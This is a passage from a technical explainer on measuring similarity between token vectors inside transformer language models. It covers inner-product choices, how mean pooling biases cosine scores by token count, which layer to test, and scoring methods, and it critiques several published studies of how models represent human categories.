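# Measuring similarity between token vectors inside transformers

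## Token vectors and the ways to compare them

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than on text. Each token, or small piece of text, gets its own vector, which the network changes layer by layer to make a prediction. Researchers compare these vectors to find out what a model treats as similar. If the vectors for "robin" and "sparrow" are close together and the vector for "chair" is further away, that is some evidence that the model represents birds as a group. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how "close" is defined, and there are many definitions.

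Comparing tokens within one model shows which pieces of text that model represents similarly. Researchers can also compare whole models by comparing one network's intermediate vectors or outputs with another's. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) surveys this kind of comparison, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) applies it to several language models.

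### From text to the residual stream

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) describes them as the bridge from raw text to the numbers that a model can work with. Tokenisers usually merge a space into the word that follows it, so " Ralph" with a space in front can be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes two tokens, "R" and "alph" (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). "The vector for Ralph" is therefore ambiguous unless the token is specified.

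A transformer's input embedding matrix is a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is that token's input embedding, the fixed vector that represents the token when it enters the model. Llemma-7B's table has 32,016 rows of 4,096 numbers each, according to *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025).

After the lookup come the layers. Each contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes every position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector already in place:

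$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after $\ell$ layers, and $x_i^{(0)}$ is the starting vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one position and one layer is the token vector, also called the hidden state. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, worked with four open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B). Each model has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 coordinates, so one token in one sentence has 33 vectors, counting the starting one.

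Older transformers also added a vector for the token's position at the start. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that most newer ones encode position later, inside the attention blocks. In these models, a token's vector at layer 0 is the same wherever the token appears.

Because the layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that this lets layers store different information in different subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining a few chosen directions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports that the models it covers keep an ordering label for certain important tokens in a small, separate subspace. A token vector is therefore a mixture that may include the token's identity, its grammar, something about its neighbours and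 a guess at the next token, all in the same 4,096 numbers.

In modern models, each block normalises the token vector before using it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this step, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Llama 2 and some other models skip the subtraction. Because of this normalisation, the overall length of a token vector has almost no effect on what the next block receives, which is a decent reason to prefer measures that ignore length. But the learned weights stretch some coordinates more than others, so the angles between the raw vectors are not exactly the angles between the vectors the block receives.

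Finally, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Each candidate $t$ has a second fixed vector, its unembedding $u_t$, and its score, or logit, is $u_t \cdot x_n^{(L)}$, the dot product with the last position's vector after the last layer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues warn against reading unembedding as the inverse of embedding, despite its name. The direct route from input embedding to unembedding helps to represent which token tends to follow which, so that "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". The model predicts tokens with similar unembeddings in similar places, but their input embeddings could still differ.

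### The same word in different contexts

A fixed vector for "bank" is the same whether the word means the side of a river or a place that holds money. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes this vector as a single point that merges the senses, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text. Attention separates the senses by adding information from the surrounding words.

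*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measures the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two different sentences, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. For more than 150 ambiguous words with unrelated meanings, the median distance in Llama-3.2-3B was 0.48 in early layers, 0.55 in middle layers and 0.48 in late layers. The distance also rose and then fell in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-32B, but the values were different. When the two sentences differed only in word order ("The cat chased the mouse", "The mouse chased the cat"), the Llama medians were lower, at 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19.

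It is less clear that the gap measures word sense. All three models are decoder-only, so a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. One example pair compares "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, only "The" comes before "bank", so the vector for "bank" cannot reflect the word "river". The reordered sentences also share all their words, unlike the "bank" sentences. The figures establish that context moves a token's vector a long way, but they don't separate the effect of the word's sense from the effect of having different neighbours.

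### Attention heads and their four matrices

An attention block runs several heads in parallel, each with four weight matrices. Three of them turn a token vector into shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head scores position $j$ for position $i$ by the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, divides the scores by a constant, and uses softmax to convert them into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. It then sums the values with those weights, multiplies the sum by the fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

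Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps. Written out, the matrices occur in two products:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

An attention head's QK matrix determines which tokens attend to which, and its OV matrix determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The QK matrix matches the second "Aunt" with the first, so the head attends to the word after the first, "Sally". The OV matrix then copies the information from "Sally" to the position of the second "Aunt".

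Each attention head compares tokens using only a small part of what their vectors contain. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common sizes for queries and keys, while the residual stream of a large model has thousands of coordinates. The QK score is relevant to measuring similarity because the model itself uses it to compare two token vectors, but it isn't a similarity measure as it stands. Swapping the two tokens generally changes the score, and a token won't necessarily score well with itself.

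### Dot products, angles and distances

The dot product of two vectors with $d$ coordinates is $x \cdot y = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k y_k$, and the length of a vector is $\|x\| = \sqrt{x \cdot x}$. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus this number. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance $\|x - y\|$, and expanding its square shows how it relates to the rest:

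$$\|x - y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\, x \cdot y$$

If all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between $x$ and $y$ is $2(1 - \cos(x,y))$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank pairs from most to least similar in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the vectors have different lengths.

Subspace projection keeps the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace and discards the rest. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are $m$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of $x$ is $UU^\top x$. The $m$ numbers in $U^\top x$ are the projection's coordinates inside the subspace, and the dot product of two projected vectors equals the dot product of their coordinates.

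Projection is one case of a more general move, which is to multiply every token vector by some matrix $B$ before comparing. The dot product after the map is

$$(Bx) \cdot (By) = x^\top B^\top B\, y = x^\top M y, \qquad M = B^\top B$$

After the map $B$, the cosine between $x$ and $y$ is $x^\top M y \,/\, \sqrt{(x^\top M x)(y^\top M y)}$ and the distance is $\|B(x - y)\| = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top M (x-y)}$, where $M = B^\top B$. Both depend on $B$ only through $M$. Applying a rotation after $B$ leaves $M$ unchanged, so the dot product, cosine and distance also stay the same.

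An inner product is a rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors, and $x^\top M y$ is such a rule. The ordinary dot product is the one where $M$ is the identity matrix. Since every symmetric $M$ that gives no vector a negative squared length can be split into some $B^\top B$, picking a linear map and picking an inner product amount to the same decision, and the token vectors alone do not settle it. (Strictly, when $B$ flattens some directions to zero, as a projection does, two different vectors can end up at distance zero and mathematicians withhold the name "inner product". The formulas work regardless, except that a vector flattened to zero has no cosine.)

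Subtracting an average vector from all the token vectors is not a map of this kind. The average cancels in $x - y$, so distances do not change, but cosines can change a great deal.

### Four words, three answers

A made-up example with three coordinates shows how much rides on the choice.

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 (animal or furniture) | Coordinate 3 (singular or plural) |
|---|---|---|---|
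| robin | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| sparrows | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| chair | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| stools | 10 | −1 | −1 |

Each vector has squared length $100 + 1 + 1 = 102$. The dot product of robin and sparrows is $100 + 1 - 1 = 100$, so their cosine is $100/102$, or 0.98. Robin and chair have the same cosine, since their dot product is $100 - 1 + 1 = 100$. Robin and stools share neither category nor number, but their cosine is still $98/102$, or 0.96. Almost all of every dot product comes from coordinate 1, which is identical in all four vectors and so can't help tell them apart. Real token vectors often have large shared components too, and unrelated tokens then have high cosines.

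| Robin compared with | sparrows | chair | stools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, all coordinates | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Euclidean distance, all coordinates | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Cosine without coordinate 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cosine on coordinate 2 alone | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cosine on coordinate 3 alone | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cosine without coordinate 1, coordinate 2 doubled | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1 |

Projection onto coordinate 2 groups the tokens by meaning, with robin and sparrows on one side and chair and stools on the other. Projection onto coordinate 3 groups them by grammar, which puts robin with chair. The vectors contain both groupings. The last row combines them, with $B = \text{diag}(0, 2, 1)$ and hence $M = \text{diag}(0, 4, 1)$, so meaning counts for more than grammar, but grammar still counts.

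In the row without coordinate 1, removing the large shared component corrects the inflated scores, but robin is still exactly as similar to chair as to sparrows. Correcting the scores is a separate task from choosing which properties the cosine should compare. In a real model, meaning and grammatical number are also harder to separate because they lie along directions that someone has to find instead of on labelled coordinates.

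Psychologists had a version of this argument decades ago. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's claim that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". Saying that John is similar to Bill tells us nothing until we add that both are keen chess players. Any two things share endless properties, so a claim of similarity has content only if it names the respect in which they are similar. Defenders of similarity could reply that people's ratings agree fairly well. Critics answered that experimenters and participants tend to bring the same unspoken constraints to the task, which makes similarity look more stable than it is.

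Medin and colleagues defended the concept of similarity. They argued that the process of comparison itself systematically fixes the respects in which things are compared. They had evidence that these respects shift with the task, since people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when the context was pets. For token vectors, the respect is $M$, which sets how much each direction counts. An attention head has an $M$ built into its weights. A researcher who computes a raw cosine also chooses an $M$, one that counts every coordinate equally, which may not suit the question.

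### What researchers look for

Most studies look for five kinds of grouping: spelling (tokens that share letters, capitalisation or a leading space), grammar (part of speech, number, tense), word sense (uses of "bank" that mean the same thing), category (birds, countries, colours) and relation (tokens linked to something else in the same way, as capitals are to their countries).

Several of these appear together in the input embeddings of RoBERTa, a 2019 model. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted all 50,265 embeddings, each a vector of 768 numbers, into 200 clusters using k-means, an algorithm that assigns every vector to the nearest of a set number of centres. They discounted 74 clusters as symbols, word fragments and the like. They list 67 of the rest as clear cases of shared meaning, including body parts, animals, time zones and family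 members. Other clusters follow grammar or form, such as those with only adjectives or only words ending in "-ing".

Different kinds of similarity also interfere with one another. First names fill two clusters, one for names with a space in front and one for names without. Colours and flavours split into a capitalised cluster and a lower-case one. One cluster holds "destroyed", "arrested" and "attacked", which share both a tense and an unpleasant meaning. The animal cluster contains both "dog" and "dogs", so category outweighed grammatical number there. K-means assigns each token to a single cluster, and these results came from using 200 centres and plain distance. Another inner product could have produced a different mix. Two people labelled the clusters by reading word lists and looking for themes, which is a lenient test. However, their second study checked the clusters against human ratings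 of words for pleasantness, concreteness and three other properties, and it also found semantic information in the clusters.

A study that compares only input embeddings cannot distinguish between a word's senses, because each token has only one input embedding. Distinguishing them requires vectors from later layers, and sentences in which the words that indicate the sense come early enough for the model to use them.

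Relations are even harder. Medin and colleagues distinguish attributes, which are true of one thing (it is red), from relations, which hold between two or more (it is larger than that). An atom resembles the solar system because something revolves around something heavier in both, not because either is hot or yellow. "Paris" and "Tokyo" may lie close together because both are cities, so showing that a model represents "capital of" requires comparing pairs, for instance by checking whether the vector difference from "France" to "Paris" points in the same direction as the one from "Japan" to "Tokyo".

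## Setting up the test: groups, tokens, layers and scores

A researcher who can choose any inner product can make many different groupings appear in the same vectors. In the four-word example, one choice put robin with sparrows and another put it with chair. Someone who tries ten measures and then looks for sensible groups in the results will probably find some, and no result would have counted against the measure. The researcher therefore has to decide which tokens should count as similar, which should not, and how to score the answer before trying any measures.

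Even with a single distance measure, the groups depend on the settings of the grouping method. In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) linked each input embedding to its $k$ nearest neighbours by cosine distance, then ran an algorithm that finds sets of tokens with unusually many links among themselves. Llama 3's 128,256 tokens fell into 7 groups at $k = 100$, 844 at $k = 50$ and 32,535 at $k = 6$. In ALBERT, a smaller and older model, large $k$ gave broad groups such as names of people and places, smaller $k$ separated places by country, and the smallest values grouped tokens mostly by word form.

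None of these is the correct number of groups. To judge the groups, the researchers compared them with public databases of personal names and of countries, states and cities. ALBERT's name and place groups had an average precision of 0.81 at $k = 75$, so about four-fifths of a group's members belonged there on average. The researchers cared less about recall, the share of all true members that a group contains, because the databases list many names that are not in the model's vocabulary.

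### Related and unrelated pairs

Reference groups can also come from psychology. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic studies from the 1970s in which people rated how well items fit categories such as bird, fruit and furniture. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Because the ratings are graded (a robin is a better example of a bird than a bat is), researchers can use the same data to test both the boundaries of a category and the ranking of items within it.

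The unrelated pairs need as much care as the related ones. If the related pairs are all pairs of bird names and the unrelated pairs are drawn at random from the vocabulary, the unrelated pairs will include word fragments, punctuation, surnames and rare strings. A measure could then get an excellent score just by separating common lower-case nouns from everything else, without any information about birds. This is a realistic worry, since the RoBERTa clusters described earlier split first names by whether they had a space in front.

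A fair unrelated partner for "robin" is a word like "chair", with the same number of tokens, leading space, capitalisation and grammatical number, and roughly the same frequency in ordinary text. Frequency biases raw cosine, as the next section explains. Spelling is harder to match because related words often share letters. For the related pair "blackbird" and "bluebird", a useful unrelated pair is "blackbird" and "blackboard", which also share many letters.

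Ambiguous words make the groups less distinct. Shani and colleagues looked up 943 of their words in WordNet, a dictionary database that lists each sense separately, and found a median of two senses and a mean of 3.47. Most of the words should therefore cause little trouble, but "running" has 52 senses and "saw" has 28. A category test should either drop such words or put them in a context that makes the intended sense clear.

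### The words around the token

A test can present a word alone, after a fixed prefix, or in a natural sentence. A word alone has no neighbours to influence it, but it lacks a preceding space, so the tokeniser may split it, as happened with "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph.

Natural sentences are closest to how people use the model, but the neighbouring words affect the result, as Scott and colleagues' figures showed. If the bird words all come from texts about gardens and the furniture words from shop catalogues, a measure could separate the two groups by topic alone. Putting every test word into the same set of sentences avoids this, but some of the sentences will be odd.

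A fixed prefix is the usual compromise. Shani and colleagues tried eight templates on eight models before settling on "This is a {word}." In a decoder-only model, a word's vector can't be affected by later words, so "Examples of {word} include" supplies only "Examples of" as context. BERT, an encoder, uses the whole template, so the same template is a slightly different test for each kind of model. "This is a" also fits "robin" much better than "rice" or "trousers", so a category full of plurals or mass nouns could separate from the others because its words fit the template badly.

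### Words of more than one token

Psychologists chose their items without considering how tokenisers would split them. In Shani and colleagues' data, the average item takes 1.65 tokens in BERT and Gemma, 2.19 in Llama and 2.35 in Mistral. Comparing items requires a single vector for each one, and the most common method is to average the vectors of the item's tokens.

This average has a flaw. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token vector as the sum of a shared vector $\mu$, identical for every token at that layer, and independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ as it was, but the noise partly cancels, and its typical length shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Words with more tokens therefore end up closer to $\mu$, and so closer to each other. For two unrelated words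 of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + \rho/m)(1 + \rho/n)}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

With $\rho = 1$, two unrelated single tokens have an expected cosine of 0.5, which is a plausible value for a transformer. The other lengths follow from the formula:

| Tokens in the two words | Expected cosine, no shared meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
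| 1 and 3 | 0.61 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.75 |

Two unrelated long words thus look more similar than two unrelated short ones. Euclidean distance has the same problem. Under the same assumptions, the expected squared distance between two averages is $\sigma^2 d\,(1/m + 1/n)$, which is a third as large for two three-token words as for two single-token words. Subtracting $\mu$ doesn't help with Euclidean distance, because it leaves distances unchanged.

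Mitra and Kumar checked whether this happens in real models. Earlier research had found that code models' representations of Java, JavaScript and Go lie close to their representations of Python. Across 164 programming problems and four code models, the ratio of token counts alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this closeness. For translated sentence pairs in Mistral 7B, it explained 23% of the variation in cosine for English and French and 33% for English and German. These texts are much longer than single words, and the pieces of one word are hardly independent draws, so the size of the effect on word tests is still unknown. According to the formula, the effect should be worst for short inputs, because going from one token to two halves the noise variance.

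Their recommended fixes include comparing only inputs of the same length, reporting token counts, and reducing anisotropy, which is the average cosine similarity between randomly drawn token vectors. I would be careful about reducing anisotropy.

By the formula, if random tokens in a model have a cosine of 0.91, the gap between one-token and three-token pairs is only 0.06. Lowering that cosine to 0.50 widens the gap to 0.25. The effect disappears only when almost none of the shared vector remains. Mitra and Kumar also propose centred kernel alignment, but it compares two sequences token by token and can't be applied to a single pair of words.

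Averaging can be the right choice. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averages over the tokens a model generated matched the arrangement of an image model's vectors better than any single token did. Shani and colleagues compared four options (the average over the word, its first token, its last token, and the average over the whole sentence) and chose the word average because its results varied least, but an artefact of length could be just as stable. They also found no link between token counts and their results, but they compared families of tokenisers, while the problem here arises between words within one model.

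The cleanest solution is to test only single-token words, which limits the test to fairly common ones. Otherwise, related and unrelated pairs should have matching token counts. Comparing the vectors of each word's last token is a useful second check because, in a decoder-only model, it is the only token in the word whose vector can reflect the whole word.

### Which layer to test

Shani and colleagues found that agreement with human categories usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers and fell in the final ones, possibly because a decoder's last layers have to produce a prediction. The likely next tokens after "This is a robin" and "This is a chair" are much the same, so the two vectors could end up close together even if earlier layers separate birds from furniture.

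Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this tension between meaning and predicted output in small transformers trained on three artificial languages. They started from a theory called neural collapse, which applies when every input has exactly one correct output and all outputs are equally common. With enough training, last-layer vectors with the same output should merge, and vectors with different outputs should all be equally far apart, so "car" would be as far from "truck" as from "dog".

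In the simplest language, each input consists of an arbitrary ID, a shade such as dark red and a shape such as small circle. The correct output is one token, such as RED_CIRCLE. There are 800 inputs but only eight possible outputs, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. The training objective treats RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE as unrelated tokens, even though their inputs share a colour.

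The researchers computed the dot product of every pair of last-layer vectors and correlated the results with two ideal patterns. In the pattern for meaning, a pair scores 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many attributes it shares. In the pattern for output, a pair scores 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. After about 30 passes through the training data, the dot products followed the pattern for meaning, almost perfectly in some models. By 10,000 passes, they had largely shifted to the pattern for output. The biggest models followed the pattern for meaning most closely early on and the pattern for output most closely later, so a lack of space doesn't explain the early grouping by meaning.

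Inputs with the same output also share every attribute, which could make grouping by output look like grouping by meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only pairs with different outputs, and the early grouping by meaning remained.

The other two languages were closer to real ones. One had template sentences whose subject and verb together restrict the object, and the other had nested phrases in which the relevant word depends on the sentence's tree structure. Both showed the same early rise and later decline in grouping by meaning, although narrow models kept more of it in the nested language. Organisation by output was generally strongest near the end of the network, while grouping by meaning could remain visible in earlier and middle layers.

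The toy results are a good reason to test several layers, and not to treat a failure at the last layer as a failure of the model. They don't show that a real model's last layer loses its semantic groups, because real language models see most of their training text once or a few times, not 10,000 times, and the same short phrase can have many continuations.

Testing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 33 scores, counting the input embeddings, and the highest of these noisy scores will be too high on average. To avoid this bias, a researcher can choose the layer using half of the groups and report its score on the other half. Controls with random subspaces and shuffled labels, covered in a later section, serve a similar purpose.

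### Four scores

The simplest score is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. If $R$ is the set of related pairs, $U$ the set of unrelated pairs and $s$ the similarity, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|U|} \sum_{r \in R} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbf{1}[s_r > s_u]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, with ties counting one half. AUC stands for "area under the curve", after another way of computing it. Suppose three related pairs have similarities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unrelated pairs have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 and the 0.7 each beat all three unrelated pairs, and the 0.4 beats two of them. That makes 8 wins out of 9 comparisons, or 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Only the order matters, so adding the same amount to every similarity changes nothing.

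Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of tokens whose closest neighbour belongs to the same group. A common variant looks at the nearest five or ten. This is a much harder test than AUC because each token's neighbours are drawn from the entire vocabulary. Suppose "robin" has 20 relatives in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a similarity threshold admits all 20 along with 0.1% of the unrelated tokens. The AUC is then at least 0.999, but the threshold has admitted about 32 unrelated tokens, so only 38% of the admitted tokens are relatives. In the worst case, all 32 are closer to "robin" than any of its relatives. The same error rate would admit about 128 unrelated tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary, and about one with a test set of 1,049 items. Neighbour scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same pool of candidates.

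We can also use nearest neighbours to test order within a group. Khatir and colleagues counted a number as locally ordered if it was among the $k$ nearest neighbours of both the number below it and the number above it. They report a score of 0.98 for ALBERT's year tokens at $k = 5$. Their scores at $k = 1$ need checking. A number then passes only if it is the single nearest neighbour of two others, so at most half of the numbers can pass, but they report 0.86 for years.

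Adjusted mutual information (AMI) compares two complete groupings of the same items. Mutual information, $I(A;B)$, is the number of bits that knowing an item's group in $A$ reveals about its group in $B$. Since even random groupings overlap somewhat, AMI subtracts the expected overlap $E[I]$ for random groupings with the same group sizes:

$$\text{AMI}(A,B) = \frac{I(A;B) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(A) + H(B)\right) - E[I]}$$

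Here $H(A)$ is the number of bits needed to specify an item's group in $A$. In the earlier example of robin, sparrows, chair and stools, the correct groups are birds and furniture. There are three ways to divide four words into two pairs. One matches the categories and shares 1 bit with them, and the other two share nothing, so $E[I] = 1/3$. A measure that finds the categories gets $(1 - 1/3)/(1 - 1/3) = 1$. One that groups the words by singular and plural gets $(0 - 1/3)/(1 - 1/3) = -0.5$, which is worse than chance.

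An AMI score depends on the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters as well as the similarity measure. Because each item goes into only one cluster, a measure that captures both category and grammatical number can still score badly.

For graded judgements, the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two lists order the same items. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. If there are $n$ items with no ties, and item $i$'s two ranks differ by $d_i$, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$. For example, if people rank four birds 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model's cosines rank them 2, 1, 4, 3, each bird's ranks differ by 1 and the correlation is $1 - 24/60 = 0.6$.

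### A full case: human categories in over 40 models

Shani and colleagues applied AMI and rank correlation to more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They clustered the 1,049 items with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They report an average AMI of about 0.45 for input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size.

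The figure of 0.45 for input embeddings is doubtful. The paper's appendix lists the input-embedding scores by model and dataset, and the highest AMI is 0.29. BERT-large gets 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16 on the three datasets, and most decoder-only models are below 0.1. The same table has negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least some of its entries must be wrong or mislabelled. The rise from 0.45 to 0.55 also compares a single layer with the best of many.

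Results for typicality were much worse, with correlations between human ratings and cosine similarity mostly below 0.2. Input embeddings from BERT-large did better, with correlations of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.25 on the three datasets, but at the model's best layer for clustering these fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. It is also unclear what the correlations measure. The main text describes the cosine between an item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", but the captions of the results tables describe the cosine between an item and the centre of its cluster, which can give a very different result.

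Shani and colleagues' explanation is that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning. They support this with a score that adds two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\, \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{c} \sum_{i \in c} \|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2$$

The first term is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's cluster provides about the item's identity. The second is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre $\bar{e}_c$ of its cluster. The relative weight of the two terms, $\beta$, is set to 1. The models' clusters had a lower $\mathcal{L}$ than the human categories, which the researchers interpreted as greater efficiency.

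This comparison is close to circular. The second term is the quantity k-means is designed to minimise, and it measures distance in the model's own space. Human categories were not fitted to that space, so they will nearly always score worse, whatever the model represents.

In the four-word example, doubling coordinate 3 makes grammatical number count for more than category. Grouping by number then gives an average squared distance of 1, and grouping into birds and furniture gives 4. Both groupings have a first term of 1 bit, so $\mathcal{L}$ is 2 for the k-means clusters and 5 for the human categories. By this score people are inefficient, even though coordinate 2 separates birds from furniture perfectly. Multiplying every vector by 10 would make the gap between the two scores a hundred times larger without changing any of the cosines.

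Other definitions of compression lead to different conclusions. Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between $\mathcal{L}$ and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, across 13 models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured how close models come to the best possible compression for predicting the text that follows. This closeness predicted benchmark performance across model families. Imel and Zaslavsky, in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, describe human colour naming as a range of near-optimal trade-offs between simplicity and information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human categories are inefficient in general. But most of the models they tested produced simple naming systems, and only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the human range.

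Behavioural evidence also gives the broader claim some support. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how people and eight models judged emotional scenarios on the same set of scales. Classifiers distinguished pairs of emotions with 0.76 accuracy from the human answers and 0.94 to 0.97 from the models' answers. So models may well have sharper categories than people, at least for emotions, but this evidence doesn't depend on $\mathcal{L}$ or on token vectors.

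Noisy human ratings and word splitting are two simpler possible explanations for the low typicality scores. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached correlations of 0.44, 0.35 and 0.44, so the ratings aren't too noisy to predict. Splitting may matter because Word2Vec has a vector for the whole word, while a transformer's input embedding for a rare word is an average of its fragments' vectors. BERT, which splits these items least, did well. Gemma 2 also splits them little and mostly did better than Llama 3, but the original Gemma has the same average token count as Gemma 2 and did poorly, so splitting can't fully explain the low scores.

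The distance measure is another candidate, since k-means uses Euclidean distance. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the analysis with cosine distance and K-medoids, a clustering method that works with any distance because it uses actual items as its centres. Correlations with typicality were still weak in their main results, which come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a token vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They scored each pair of words by the number of active directions the words shared, divided by the number active in either. This score recovered the human categories no better than cosine did, and its correlations with typicality were near zero for most categories.

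So changing the clustering method doesn't recover typicality. But both studies computed cosine similarity on the dense vectors without correcting them, and a few very large coordinates could hide a typicality order in the rest of the vector.

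## Cosine similarity on raw vectors and how to correct it

Plain cosine similarity works fairly well on the input embeddings of many models, but much less well on vectors from later layers. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) computed the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in dozens of open models. In one large group of these models, including Llama 3 8B, Phi 4 and DeepSeek R1, nearly all pairs have a cosine close to zero, and the few high values form a tail on the positive side.

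The cosine between two random directions in a space with $d$ coordinates averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. Guha uses the mean plus two standard deviations as the threshold for separating real relationships from accidental similarity. This threshold would be 0.03 for random directions, and it is 0.06 for Llama 3 8B. Training has spread the cosines out a little, but most pairs of tokens are still almost at right angles.

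The tail consists largely of spelling variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Pairs related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", also stand out, but less. Guha's line is only a rule of thumb. If the cosines followed a bell curve, about 2% of all pairs would lie above it whatever the model had learned. With Llama 3's vocabulary, that is roughly 2,900 pairs for each token, so a cosine just above the line is very weak evidence that a particular pair is related.

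In a second group of mostly smaller models, average cosines typically lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the line is at 0.28 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.36 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Nearly all of these models are tied, which means they use one matrix as both input embedding and unembedding. Tying can't fully explain the difference between the groups, because a few tied models have cosines near zero and some untied models don't. A cosine of 0.2 is exceptional in Llama 3 8B but ordinary in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, so thresholds do not carry over from one model to another.

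### Why tokens with similar uses get similar vectors

Nobody tells a language model that "cat" and "dog" are related. Its training consists of small adjustments that improve its predictions of the next token, and Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, worked out what these adjustments do to the input embedding $e_s$ of a token $s$:

$$\frac{d e_s}{dt} = r_s \sum_{t'} P(t' \mid s)\, u_{t'} + \text{remaining terms}$$

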